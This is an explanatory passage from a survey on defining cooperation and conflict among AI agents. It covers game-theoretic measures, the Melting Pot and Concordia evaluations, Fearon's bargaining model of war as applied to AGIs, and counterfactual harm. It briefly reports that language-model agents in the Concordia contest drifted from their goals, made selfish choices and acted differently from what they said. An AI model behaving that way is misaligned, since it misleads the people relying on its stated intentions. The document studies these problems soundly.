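But a match reveals only a small part of a policy. In a 200-round match, even a policy that depends only on its partner's past moves must specify what to do after 2²⁰⁰ − 1 different histories, and only 200 of them occur. A policy that defects unless its partner cooperates in round 15 looks like Always Defect to a partner who never cooperates. The practical advantage of policies over objectives is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on testing the agent with varied partners.

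*Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) defines a policy as cooperative if it could be paired with some partner's policy to maximise the players' total expected reward. An agent's policy can therefore still count as cooperative when its actual partner behaves badly.

In the running example of the prisoner's dilemma, the highest total payoff requires both players to cooperate in every round. A policy that can help achieve this must cooperate as long as neither player has defected, so the definition here is equivalent to Axelrod's niceness. Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and GRIM qualify, but Always Defect does not. GRIM qualifies despite being unforgiving because the definition ignores how a policy treats partners who have defected.

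In other games it is much too permissive. If T is 8 instead of 5, the highest total in a round is 8, which the players get when exactly one defects. Every policy without randomness then counts as cooperative, because a partner could predict its moves and always do the opposite. Even Always Defect counts, because it reaches the highest total when paired with Always Cooperate. Two copies of Always Cooperate would each count as cooperative but fall short of the highest total together.

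Nguyen and colleagues' policies map the current state to an action, so they can express Tit for Tat only if the state records the partner's last move. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* notes that the current state usually lacks this information, and that an agent needs some memory to maintain cooperation without making itself exploitable.

### Objectives in new situations

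Although Nguyen and colleagues label policies, they try to produce cooperation by changing the agent's objective. Their agent loses reward when it believes it has given its partner less than the partner expected. In one of their stag hunts, both players get 40 if they hunt stag and 20 if they hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 30 and the stag hunter gets 0. If the agent thinks its partner expects 30, and it loses more than 2 points for each point of the partner's disappointment, it prefers stag even when it is sure the partner will hunt hare.

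A designer might therefore care about objectives, because an objective applies even to situations missing from the record of an agent's past moves. If the selfish reciprocator and the sum-maximiser each meet a stranger for a single round and expect the stranger to cooperate, the first defects and the second cooperates, a difference that their 200 rounds with Tit for Tat would not have revealed.

However, an objective alone does not guarantee good behaviour or good results. The altruistic drivers in the traffic example gave up a fast road but saved nobody any time, and the average journey was longer. They would still count as cooperative under a definition based only on objectives, so it is reasonable to question how useful that label is.

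### Crediting an agent with an outcome

The case for defining cooperativeness by outcomes is that people want cooperative agents for the outcomes they produce. A shared fishery recovers or collapses regardless of what the fishers intended. An agent can also sometimes observe outcomes when it can't observe its partner's moves. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), as Baumann describes it, presents a method that lets an agent stop cooperating when its own past rewards suggest that its partner isn't cooperating.

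Judging an agent's cooperativeness by the outcome is difficult because both agents produce it. When Tit for Tat and Always Defect finish with a total of 403, the total doesn't show which of them was responsible. One way to divide the credit is to replace one agent and see how the total changes. Replacing Tit for Tat with Always Cooperate raises the total to 1,000, while replacing the defector with Always Cooperate raises it to 1,200. By this measure, Always Cooperate is a better partner for a defector than Tit for Tat is, but replacing the defector improves the total more.

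### Estimating a partner's weight and mirroring it

Baumann proposes an agent that uses policy, objective and outcome. The agent maximises its own expected payoff plus α times its partner's, and sets α to its estimate of the weight its partner gives to the agent's payoff. This extends Tit for Tat to games that allow partial cooperation. Earlier agents switched between full cooperation and full defection, which Baumann considers a poor response to a partner who cooperates somewhat. A forgiving version of Baumann's agent adds a small ε to the estimate.

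The agent can estimate its partner's weight, β, in two ways. It can start with a probability for each possible weight and update those probabilities after every move, based on how likely the move was under each weight. Or it can keep a running average of its own rewards and look for the β that would have produced them. Baumann warns that an agent that misunderstands its environment, or how its partner sees the environment, may mistake cooperation for defection.

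The running prisoner's dilemma shows how coarse the estimate can be. Suppose the agent initially considers every β from 0 to 1 equally likely. If a partner expects defection and defects, the agent learns only that β is below 1/4. More defections of the same kind add no information, so its average estimate stays at 1/8. If the bonus ε is above 1/8, the agent's own α then exceeds 1/4, and it cooperates with a constant defector for the rest of the match.

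A selfish reciprocator produces the opposite error. It cooperates in every round, so an agent that analyses each round separately concludes that β is at least 2/3, when β is really 0. For most of the match the mistake does no harm, because the reciprocator cooperates in return. The estimated β is a useful summary of how the partner behaves, even though it does not correctly measure what the partner wants.

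A further problem is that two mirroring agents can match each other at any level of cooperation. Whether they end up near 0 or near 1 depends on their initial estimates and on ε. Baumann reports no experiments with this agent and assumes without proof that joint welfare rises with both weights. The cost-sharing game described earlier, in which altruism can keep both players at the expensive facility, suggests that this assumption holds only under some conditions.

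### Which evidence fits which purpose

Someone choosing a partner for a long series of dealings mainly needs evidence about policy: how the agent opens, what it does after a defection, and whether it returns to cooperation. The objective may not matter. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), many objectives can fit the data no matter how much there is, but identifying the right one is often unnecessary because all the plausible ones lead to the same result in a given application. For example, if an agent will only ever play long matches with Tit for Tat, it doesn't matter whether its α is 0 or 1.

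The agent's objective matters a great deal if the agent will make one-off decisions or if its partners won't be able to reciprocate. The relevant evidence is then how the agent behaves in rounds it knows are the last, with partners whose behaviour it cannot influence, and in games with different payoffs for exploiting a partner. The tester also has to show that the agent understood each situation, because an agent that doesn't notice a chance to exploit its partner may appear to care about that partner.

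A government or platform that sets the rules for many agents needs evidence about outcomes, including how the total changes when one kind of agent replaces another. Baumann calls this the planner's perspective, in contrast to an individual player's. A planner also benefits from knowing how the agents reached their scores. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) reports average payoffs in a repeated trust game together with each model's cooperation rate and its betrayal rate, which is how often it defects after its partner has cooperated. In the running prisoner's dilemma example, an agent can average 3 points per round either through constant mutual cooperation or by exploiting its partner in three rounds out of every five and letting the partner exploit it in the other two. If it exploits its partner in the first three rounds of each cycle, its betrayal rate is 2/3 instead of 0, and its partner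 averages 2 points instead of 3.

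## Can an agent be cooperative apart from a game and its partners?

On one view, cooperativeness is a trait that an agent carries from one situation to the next, so we can call an artificial agent cooperative without saying at what or with whom, as we often do with people. On the other view, it is a relation between an agent, a game and a set of partners, so calling an agent cooperative is incomplete without naming the game and the partners.

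The relational view starts from observed behavior. In a 200-round match, Tit for Tat cooperates 200 times with a partner that always cooperates and once with a partner that always defects. A defender of the trait view can answer that Tit for Tat followed the same policy in both matches. Cooperativeness could be a fixed rule whose effects vary with circumstances, just as glass is fragile even though it breaks only when something hits it. The dispute is then about whether anyone can call one such rule more cooperative than another without first choosing the circumstances.

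### How payoffs change cooperation

Grinberg and Hristova credit Anatol Rapoport and Chammah, in 1965, with a number called the cooperation index:

(R − P) / (T − S).

The numerator is what each player gains when both switch from defecting to cooperating. The denominator is the difference between the best and worst payoffs. The index lies between 0 and 1 in every prisoner's dilemma, and players tend to cooperate more when it is higher. Rapoport returned to the index two years later in *A note on the "index of cooperation" for Prisoner's Dilemma* (1967).

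In the running prisoner's dilemma the index is 2/5, or 0.4. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that gave 62 students 15 games. One was a much milder dilemma with payoffs of T = 12, R = 10.8, P = 4.8 and S = 4.6, so its index is 6/7.4, or 0.81. Defection was still the better choice for a selfish player, but 65% of the students cooperated.

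The table adds a third game, made up for comparison, and the altruism weights at which cooperation becomes worthwhile in each.

| | Running game | Milder game | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, R, P, S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 12, 10.8, 4.8, 4.6 | 5, 4.5, 2.5, 0 |
| Cooperation index | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.4 |
| α needed to cooperate with a cooperator | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| α needed to cooperate with a defector | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1 |

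An agent with α = 0.2 always defects in the running game and always cooperates in the milder one. Its concern for its partner is the same in both, which fits the trait view. But an observer who saw only one game would call it a defector or a cooperator depending on which game it was.

The index alone does not determine how an agent behaves. The third game has the same index as the running game, but an agent with α = 1/2 cooperates only with defectors in the running game and only with cooperators in the third. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma* that several experiments have found different rates of cooperation in games with the same index.

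Gächter and colleagues varied three incentives separately: the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, the temptation to exploit a cooperator, and the risk, meaning the loss from cooperating with a defector. Across three experiments with 1,993 people, cooperation reliably rose with the gain from mutual cooperation. Greater temptation clearly reduced cooperation only when people played several games with different payoffs, and risk had no significant effect. An earlier analysis of 73 games by Friederike Mengel had found that risk mattered most. When Gächter and colleagues kept only the games in which T > R > P > S and mutual cooperation gives the highest total, the effect of risk was no longer significant, so her finding depended on which games were in the sample.

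### Agents that learn in different environments

In Gathering, the apple-collecting game, Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a beam hit removed a player from the game. After 40 million training steps, agents trained with scarce apples and long removals fired the beam more often than agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals. The learning method was the same throughout, so the difference came from the environment.

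The researchers also varied the size of the learners' neural networks. Agents with larger networks fired more in Gathering but hunted alone less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behavior is to learn. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. The larger of two otherwise identical learners is therefore less cooperative in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack.

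A defender of the trait view could object that training produced a new policy each time, so nobody observed one agent in two games. That is true, but a policy trained for one such game usually can't play another, because each game has its own observations and actions. The learning method does carry over, but its cooperativeness depended on the game. Agents built on language models are better suited to testing the trait view, since the same agent can play any game described in words. Their cooperation still depends on their partners, as the earlier experiments with Llama 3 and other models showed.

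### Averaging over games and partners

The main formal answer to this dependence is to average over it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure of intelligence based on how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. A cooperative counterpart averages over partners as well:

C(π) = Σ w(G) × s(G, π).

Here π is the agent's policy, G is a scenario (a game together with a set of partners), s(G, π) is the agent's score in that scenario, and w(G) is the scenario's weight. The weights sum to 1. C(π) is a single number for the agent, as the trait view requires, although its calculation depends on games and partners.

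Someone has to choose the weights, and Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight. They appealed to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The appeal is even harder to defend for cooperation. The maker of a self-driving car, for example, needs to know how the car behaves among human drivers, however complicated they are.

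### Residents and visitors in Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a practical test. Each test scenario combines a "substrate" (the map, objects and rules) with a "background population" (the other agents). Agents may train on the substrate as much as their designers like, but they don't meet the background population until the test. The original collection had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios.

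The agents under test are called focal. Their score in a scenario with m focal players is

(1/m) × (sum of the focal players' expected rewards),

which leaves out what the background players earn. In resident mode, focal players outnumber background players, and in visitor mode they are in the minority. A third mode fills every place with copies of one policy, to see what happens if everyone behaves that way. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) adds roles, so that players in the same game can have different positions.

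Suppose four agents each play one round of the running prisoner's dilemma with each of the other three, and all the background players cooperate. The average payoffs per round are:

| | Resident mode: three focal, one background | Visitor mode: one focal, three background |
|---|---|---|
| Focal agents always cooperate | focal 3, background 3 | focal 3, background 3 |
| Focal agents always defect | focal 2.33, background 0 | focal 5, background 2 |

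The cooperators get the higher focal score in resident mode, but the defectors get it in visitor mode. Defectors do badly as a majority because they mostly meet one another, while a lone defecting visitor can exploit everyone. The focal score therefore measures how well agents do among others, which is not always the same as how cooperative they are. The cooperators rank higher in both modes when judged by the background players' payoffs, which Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues propose as a secondary measure.

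The two measures also disagreed in their experiments. They trained agents with three learning algorithms, once on individual rewards and once on rewards shared among all players, which corresponds to α = 1. Overall, the agents trained on shared rewards had lower focal scores. Some had learned only to cooperate, and defectors exploited them in the test. Yet background players earned more on average when playing with agents trained on shared rewards. The result also varied by game. In Clean Up, only agents trained on shared rewards learned policies significantly better than random play.

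### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) extended the approach to language models. Concordia is a simulator in which agents describe in words what they want to do, and a separate program called the game master decides what happens. The paper defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals that bring mutual gains across many environments and partners.

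The protocol keeps the substrate separate from the background population. In a resident scenario, most players follow the focal policy and a minority follow the background policy. If that minority is uncooperative, the scenario tests whether the majority keeps cooperating. In a visitor scenario, one focal agent joins a background majority. If that majority is cooperative, the scenario tests whether the focal agent can learn its customs.

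The contest's designers first divide the possible strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones. They then score the focal agent by the proportion of players in the scenario who follow jointly cooperative strategies. This avoids comparing one player's payoffs with another's, but it depends on the designers' judgement. In one of the contest's substrates, workers decide whether to strike for higher wages, and a worker who stays on the job counts as defecting, though the employer might consider that worker cooperative.

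The proportion also depends on the other players. In a five-player scenario, a focal agent that defects among four unconditional cooperators scores 4/5, while one that cooperates among four unconditional defectors scores 1/5. Scores are therefore comparable only between agents that face the same scenario, and the designers have to choose scenarios in which the focal agent's behaviour makes a difference.

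The 2024 contest put a simplified version of the protocol into practice. It drew 197 participants and 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent. Every agent ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote the code around it, which handled such things as memory and reasoning steps. There were five substrates:

- **Reality Show:** contestants talk and then play a prisoner's dilemma, chicken or a stag hunt.
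- **Pub Coordination:** friends with different tastes try to choose the same pub, which may turn out to be closed.
- **Haggling:** merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- **Labor Collective Action:** workers decide each day whether to strike or work.
- **State Formation:** two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance.

Teams practised on public scenarios for two months, and the organisers then tested the final agents on 14 unseen scenarios. The contest scored each agent on its own results rather than on the proportion of cooperators. A language model assigned the rewards, on the assumption that agents in these scenarios had to cooperate well to do well. How well the score measures cooperation depends heavily on that assumption, since the organisers report that the test scenarios also contained opportunities to exploit other agents' mistakes.

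The average score was 0.43, on a scale where 0 was the lowest possible reward in each scenario and 1 the highest. Only five entries did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. The organisers had tagged some scenarios in advance as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, and the average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower for each of these tags. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the scenarios test cooperation, although tagged scenarios could also be harder for other reasons.

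In the records of play, agents lost track of their task, made selfish choices and drifted from their goals. Contestants complained that agents' actions did not match what they said. Several also reported much higher scores in practice than in the final test, which suggests they had tuned their agents to the practice scenarios. All entries used the same small model from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

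### When the ranking depends on the mix

The contest also produced a reversal like those in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Smith and colleagues ranked entries mainly by Elo, a chess rating system based on wins and losses. An entry called MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, led the evaluation with 1588 points. In a final round, the five best entries and the rational agent played one another, and MegaMind came last of the six with 1433. The winner, taehun_cgcal, had come fourth in the evaluation. It looked for common ground with the other agents while also considering its own profit.

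Some of this may be chance. Under the usual Elo formula, MegaMind's original 24-point lead over taehun_cgcal means it would be expected to win only about 53% of their contests, and Smith and colleagues warn that Elo is unreliable when agents are close. The rankings also depended on how results were combined. In the final round, MegaMind ranked fourth instead of last under voting rules that treat comparisons between agents like ballots. In the evaluation, taehun_cgcal ranked anywhere from second to eighth under such rules, and thirteenth under an experimental method.

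In the running prisoner's dilemma, the ranking of two agents can reverse when their partner changes, even with no chance involved. Suppose each agent in the previous section's 200-round matches is scored by the combined total for both players. Always Cooperate gets 1,000 both with a partner that always defects and with a Reformer, which switches to cooperation once the agent defects. Tit for Tat gets 403 with the constant defector and 1,194 with the Reformer.

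| Share of Reformers among the partners | Always Cooperate | Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 482 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 799 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,115 |

Tit for Tat moves ahead once Reformers make up more than about 75% of the partners. The two agents, the game and the score are the same in both tests.

Some comparisons don't depend on the mix. Tit for Tat produced a higher total than Always Defect with each of the four partners in the previous section, so it ranks higher however a tester weights them. A supporter of the trait view could settle for calling one agent more cooperative than another when it scores at least as well in every scenario and better in some. This would leave many pairs of agents unranked, including Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat.

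Even this fails if every possible partner counts. Suppose a partner called the Contrarian cooperates in the first round, then plays the opposite of the agent's first move for the rest of the match. Always Defect and the Contrarian together score 1,000, while Tit for Tat and the Contrarian together score 407. We could give the Contrarian a low weight because nobody is likely to meet one, but then the ranking depends on which partners are likely.

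### Learning to cooperate with an unfamiliar population

In the running game, an agent can't fully avoid the problem by adapting to its partner. GRIM defects forever once its partner defects, so an agent must open with cooperation to get the highest total with it. But to get the highest total with the Contrarian, the agent must open with defection. No agent can be sure of opening correctly with both unless it knows in advance which partner it has.

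Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok study the problem for whole populations in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (2024). Their agent plays a repeated two-player game without knowing its partner's payoffs. Members of the partner's population are compatible, meaning they do well with one another, and consistent, meaning each earns nearly as much as its best single action would have.

These assumptions don't guarantee that a newcomer can cooperate with the population. Its members may begin each match with a handshake, a sequence of moves that tells the partner which payoffs they have. With two actions and a three-move handshake, a player can open in 8 ways and a pair can open in 64. In the example that Loftin and colleagues analyse, where all 64 are equally likely, a newcomer who has seen M of them fails with probability

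7/8 × (64 − M)/64.

That is 88% for a newcomer who has seen none and 44% for one who has seen half. After a failed handshake, the partner falls back on a cautious strategy that may never reveal what it wants.

Loftin and colleagues therefore let the agent study records of the population's members playing one another. They measure its success by "altruistic regret", which is how far the partner's payoff falls short of what the partner would get in its least favourite Pareto-optimal equilibrium. How much the records help depends on the population:

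- **Consistent but not compatible:** even unlimited records may not be enough, because the members may reach poor outcomes with one another and have no habit of revealing their payoffs.
- **Compatible but not consistent:** one wrong move may bring permanent punishment, as with GRIM, so the agent has to copy a member perfectly.
- **Both:** the agent needs to copy a member only for the opening part of the match.

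The method for the last case is called imitate-then-commit. The agent copies the population's behaviour for a number of rounds, observes both players' average behaviour, and then commits to a strategy for the rest of the match. It chooses a strategy to which the partner's best response gives the partner at least as much as it got before. A consistent partner will find a response nearly as good as the best one.

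Imitating fewer rounds can greatly reduce the number of recorded matches the agent needs. The bound on that number contains the factor N^(2(r + 1)), where N is the number of actions and r is the number of rounds the agent imitates. With two actions, this factor is 4,096 if the agent imitates 5 rounds, and 2⁴⁰², a number with more than 120 digits, if it imitates all 200 rounds of a match.

But the standard of success is low. The only equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so in the running game the agent has no altruistic regret as long as its partner averages 1 point per round. The result also covers only the population whose records the agent has studied. If another population uses the same opening moves to mean something else, what the agent has learned could mislead it, and it would need that population's records too.

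## Is conflict avoidable loss or harm to others?

Conflict, as a failure to cooperate, can be defined as either avoidable loss or harm to others. Under the first definition, conflict is an outcome that every party could have improved on by agreement. For example, a newcomer who misreads a population's opening moves may leave both sides with less than they could have had. Under the second, conflict is an action by one agent that leaves others worse off than some baseline, as when a newcomer robs the population and keeps what it takes.

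### Conflict as avoidable loss

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) is about artificial general intelligences, hypothetical AI systems at least as capable as people. It defines "costly conflict" as an outcome that all the agents involved like less than some other outcome. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "conflict" for any outcome of a mixed-motive game for which a Pareto improvement exists, but acknowledges that the word often has a narrower meaning. Its examples include wars, lawsuits and the depletion of a shared natural resource.

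The definition is broad. Two hare hunters in the stag hunt above are in conflict because both would prefer to hunt stag together, even though neither has done anything to the other. Clifton and colleagues concede that their definition does not single out especially bad conflicts.

The definition of conflict as avoidable loss also covers groups that ruin a resource without fighting. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a test in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Among the 15 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Each collapse counts as conflict under this definition if restraint would have given every agent more.

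### The bargaining model of war

It is puzzling when parties fail to agree on an outcome they all prefer. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) put this puzzle at the centre of the study of war. Suppose two states dispute a prize of $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole prize with an equal chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30, even one as uneven as $31 and $69.

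More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let A's chance of winning be p, and let the two sides' costs be c_A and c_B. Both prefer peace if A's share is between

p − c_A and p + c_B.

The width of this range is the combined cost of fighting, here $40. A change in military strength shifts the range but doesn't eliminate it. If A's chance of winning were 70%, the range would run from $50 to $90.

Expected gains on both sides are therefore not enough to explain a war. In the example, both sides expect to gain from fighting but would still rather have half the prize. War is also wasteful after the fact, whoever wins. The winner ends up with $80 and the loser with −$20, but they would have had $100 and $0 if the loser had handed over the prize without a fight.

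The argument assumes that the sides know there is one true probability of victory, that they don't enjoy gambling, and that they can divide the prize.

### Why the sides may still fight

One of Fearon's explanations for war is private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it. If each side is sure that it will win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. But rational leaders would know that the other side may have information they lack. Both sides could gain by sharing what they know, so Fearon asks what stops them.

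Suppose A can make one demand, which B must either accept or fight. A doesn't know whether war would cost B $20 or $40. B will accept a demand for $70 in either case, because it leaves B with $30 and war is worth at most that much to B. B will accept a demand for $90 only if its cost of war is $40. If B fights, A gets the $30 that war is worth to A. The larger demand has the higher expected payoff if A thinks B's cost is $40 with probability above 2/3, so A may knowingly accept almost a one-in-three risk of war.

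B could announce that its cost is $20, but it would say so in either case, so A learns nothing. Mobilising troops is more convincing because a less determined state might not dare to do it, but it can also cause the war it was meant to prevent. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side about a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. Fearon argues that the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's mere claims about this intelligence, and that explaining how it planned to win would have made Japan less likely to win.

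*War Is in the Error Term* objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. In the example, the same demand for $90 leads to peace with one kind of B and war with the other, so even someone who knew everything A knew could predict only the probability of war.

The sides may also fight because they can't commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either side, and no split gives both sides that much. Both would still prefer an even split to war, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. Repeated play doesn't help if the victim of a surprise attack may not survive to retaliate.

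A shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose the prize is worth $100 every year, each side values next year's share at 90% of this year's, and a single war costing each side $20 would permanently settle who gets it. If A's chance of winning is 50% now but will be above about 56% from next year on, Fearon's formula implies that B should attack now, even if A offers it the whole prize this year. B fears the peace terms that A will be able to demand later, rather than a later attack.

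Fearon's third explanation, which he finds less convincing, is that the parties cannot divide what they are fighting over, such as a throne. They can often pay compensation, take turns or draw lots instead, as Mafia bosses have apparently done with construction contracts. A coin toss for a $100 throne is worth $50 to each claimant. But Clifton and colleagues point out that the loser of the toss has no reason to give way, since fighting is still worth $30, so the coin toss also requires commitment. They add that if nothing can compensate the loser, war isn't inefficient for those who choose it. War is still inefficient by Fearon's after-the-fact test, because the winner could have had the throne without fighting.

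### What changes for AI agents

Advanced AI systems might remove some of these obstacles. Clifton and colleagues suggest that these systems could let their counterparts inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. However, these abilities may come after the ability to start a destructive conflict, and making threats more credible could encourage agents to make more threats.

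Clifton and colleagues add that conflict can also arise because agents commit themselves before they know what the others have committed to, a cause that Fearon's model leaves out. In chicken, with the payoffs used above, going straight is the better choice for a driver who thinks the other is more than 50% likely to swerve. If both drivers think so and commit to going straight, they crash, even though both may have judged the odds sensibly.

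Agents may also have preferences that mean they lose little or nothing from conflict. With an altruism weight of −1/2, each side in the $100 dispute would demand at least about $43 instead of $30. At −1, only an even split would be as good as war for both, and no split would be better for both. Two such agents could destroy $40 without being in conflict by Clifton and colleagues' definition, because neither would regret it. A definition that counts this war as conflict would have to use the agents' material payoffs instead of their objectives.

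### Harm and its baseline

The definition of conflict as harm doesn't ask whether the parties could all have done better. It compares a victim's position with a baseline. In philosophy, the most widely accepted account says that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula by choosing a default action for comparison:

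harm = expected value of max(0, payoff under the default action − actual payoff).

Because negative differences count as zero, an action's benefits in some cases don't cancel its harm in others. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is 80% with both, but half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it. Treatment 2's expected harm is therefore 0.1 deaths per patient, and treatment 1's is zero. Calculating this harm requires not only survival rates but also a causal model of what would have happened to the same patient under a different action.

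Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default payoff instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The person's payoff is below the default.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused that payoff rather than a higher one.

The two approaches differ on whether a doctor does harm by prescribing the standard drug when it sets off a rare allergic reaction. Under Richens and colleagues' formula, the doctor has done no harm if prescribing that drug is the default action. Beckers and colleagues say the doctor has clearly harmed the patient, who ended up below the default payoff.

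Beckers and colleagues also use a more elaborate test of causation. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, so comparing what happened with what would have happened without the drone attack shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues' test holds fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill the refugees, and on that assumption the refugees would have lived if the drone had not attacked. Richens and colleagues have a more complex version of their own definition for such cases. They object that Beckers and colleagues' definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and is too hard to compute except in simple models.

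In the running prisoner's dilemma, the choice of baseline decides almost everything:

| Baseline | Defecting against a cooperator (partner gets 0) | Defecting against a defector (partner gets 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Default action: cooperate | harm of 3 | harm of 4 |
| Default action: defect | no harm | no harm |
| Default payoff: 1 | harm | no harm |
| Default payoff: 3 | harm | harm |

If cooperation is the default action, a player who refuses to be exploited does the most harm, because cooperating would have given the partner 5. If defection is the default, no one can do harm, and a player who cooperates benefits the partner. A default payoff of 1 leads to the most natural conclusions, that exploiting a cooperator is harmful and defending oneself is not. Turner's definition, by contrast, can count both as defection.

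Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default. They compare a customer who leaves no tip in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, with one who does the same in a European country where nobody expects a tip. The actions and payoffs are the same, but only the American waiter has been harmed. They regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows exactly where disagreements about harm lie. It also means that parties who disagree about what each is entitled to will have conflicting views of who harmed whom.

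### Theft, refused trade and war

The two definitions give different verdicts on theft and refused trade:

| Case | Baseline payoffs | Actual payoffs | Avoidable loss? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of $5 at no cost to the thief | 0, 0 | 5, −5 | no | yes |
| Refusal of a trade worth $2 to each | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | yes | no |
| War over $100 | 50, 50 | 30, 30 on average | yes | yes |
| Peaceful even split of $100 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | no | no |

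The theft only moves money, so no other division of it would be better for both. If "costly" means that the harmful action must cost the agent something, this theft doesn't count as conflict. Now suppose the thief spends $1 on a crowbar to steal $5, for a net gain of $4. Both would have been better off if the owner had handed over $4.50 without a break-in, so the theft is now an avoidable loss as well. Requiring a cost therefore excludes the main case that the harm definition covers and the avoidable-loss definition misses, so a definition meant to cover theft should not include that requirement.

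Refusing the trade harms nobody if the baseline is no trade. But if the two people had traded every week for years and one relied on it, a baseline that includes the trade would be reasonable, and refusing would be harmful.

War counts as conflict under both definitions, but the amounts differ. Compared with an even split, the winner gains $30 and the loser loses $70. Each side has an even chance of winning, so its expected harm is $35 (half of $70), but its expected overall loss is only $20. The $15 difference is the expected gain from winning (half of $30), which Richens and colleagues' formula counts separately as a benefit.

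The baseline also determines who the victim is. Suppose A already holds the whole $100 and B attacks. A's expected payoff falls from $100 to $30 while B's rises from $0 to $30, so B has gained by harming A. The avoidable-loss definition does not depend on who held the prize. It counts the war as a loss because both sides would have preferred, for example, that A pay B $35 not to attack, but this means it also treats paying off an aggressor as successfully avoiding conflict.

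An agent can pass either test and still be a poor partner. An agent that refuses all dealings with others does them no harm relative to a baseline of no trade, and one that steals without wasting anything causes no avoidable loss.

### Retaliation after a mistake

Punishment is a special case because it deliberately lowers a partner's payoff, often to sustain cooperation. It is most clearly wasteful when it responds to a mistake. After one accidental defection, two Tit for Tat players take turns defecting, which lowers their average payoff from 3 to 2.5 per round. Over 100 rounds, each player loses 50 points unless another accident interrupts the pattern.

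Whether this counts as conflict depends on the period over which an observer adds up the payoffs:

| | Each round separately | The whole match |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable loss | no, because 5 and 0 is Pareto optimal | yes, because both prefer 3 to 2.5 |
| Harm, with a default payoff of 1 | yes, because someone gets 0 | no, because both average 2.5 |

The victim of the accident could end the exchange by not retaliating. It would then get 3 in every later round instead of alternating between 5 and 0. This is better even for a selfish player if the chance of another round is always above 2/3. Two GRIM players lose more from one accident, because it soon leaves them with 1 point each per round for the rest of the match.

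However, the victim may not know that the defection was an accident. A partner who defected on purpose would also call it a mistake, just as a state that would lose a lot in a war would claim that it would lose little. Mistaken retaliation is therefore another loss that results from players having private information and a reason to misrepresent it. If the partner would have kept defecting until someone punished it, the same retaliation would have been worth the loss it caused. A threat does no harm if nobody has to carry it out, as when two GRIM players cooperate throughout.

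### Which definition for which purpose

Someone designing a negotiation procedure, or judging how well a group of agents works together, needs the avoidable-loss definition. It requires no baseline or common unit and doesn't assign blame, but the observer has to know which outcomes were possible and how each party ranked them. Wars and lawsuits are easy to classify, because any spending on the fight shows that both sides could have reached the same result while spending less. Missed agreements are harder to detect, because parties who exaggerate their demands to each other have the same reason to exaggerate them to an observer.

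A court deciding who is liable, or a developer trying to restrain a single agent, needs the harm definition. To apply it, they have to know the victim's payoff, what that payoff would have been if the agent had acted differently, and which baseline applies, but not everything the parties might have agreed to. To restrain an agent that acts for a user, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the user's payoff, where λ measures how strongly the agent avoids harm. If a designer subtracted the same penalty from an agent's own payoff, the agent would avoid pushing others below the baseline but, unlike an agent with an altruism weight, would have no reason to raise them above it.

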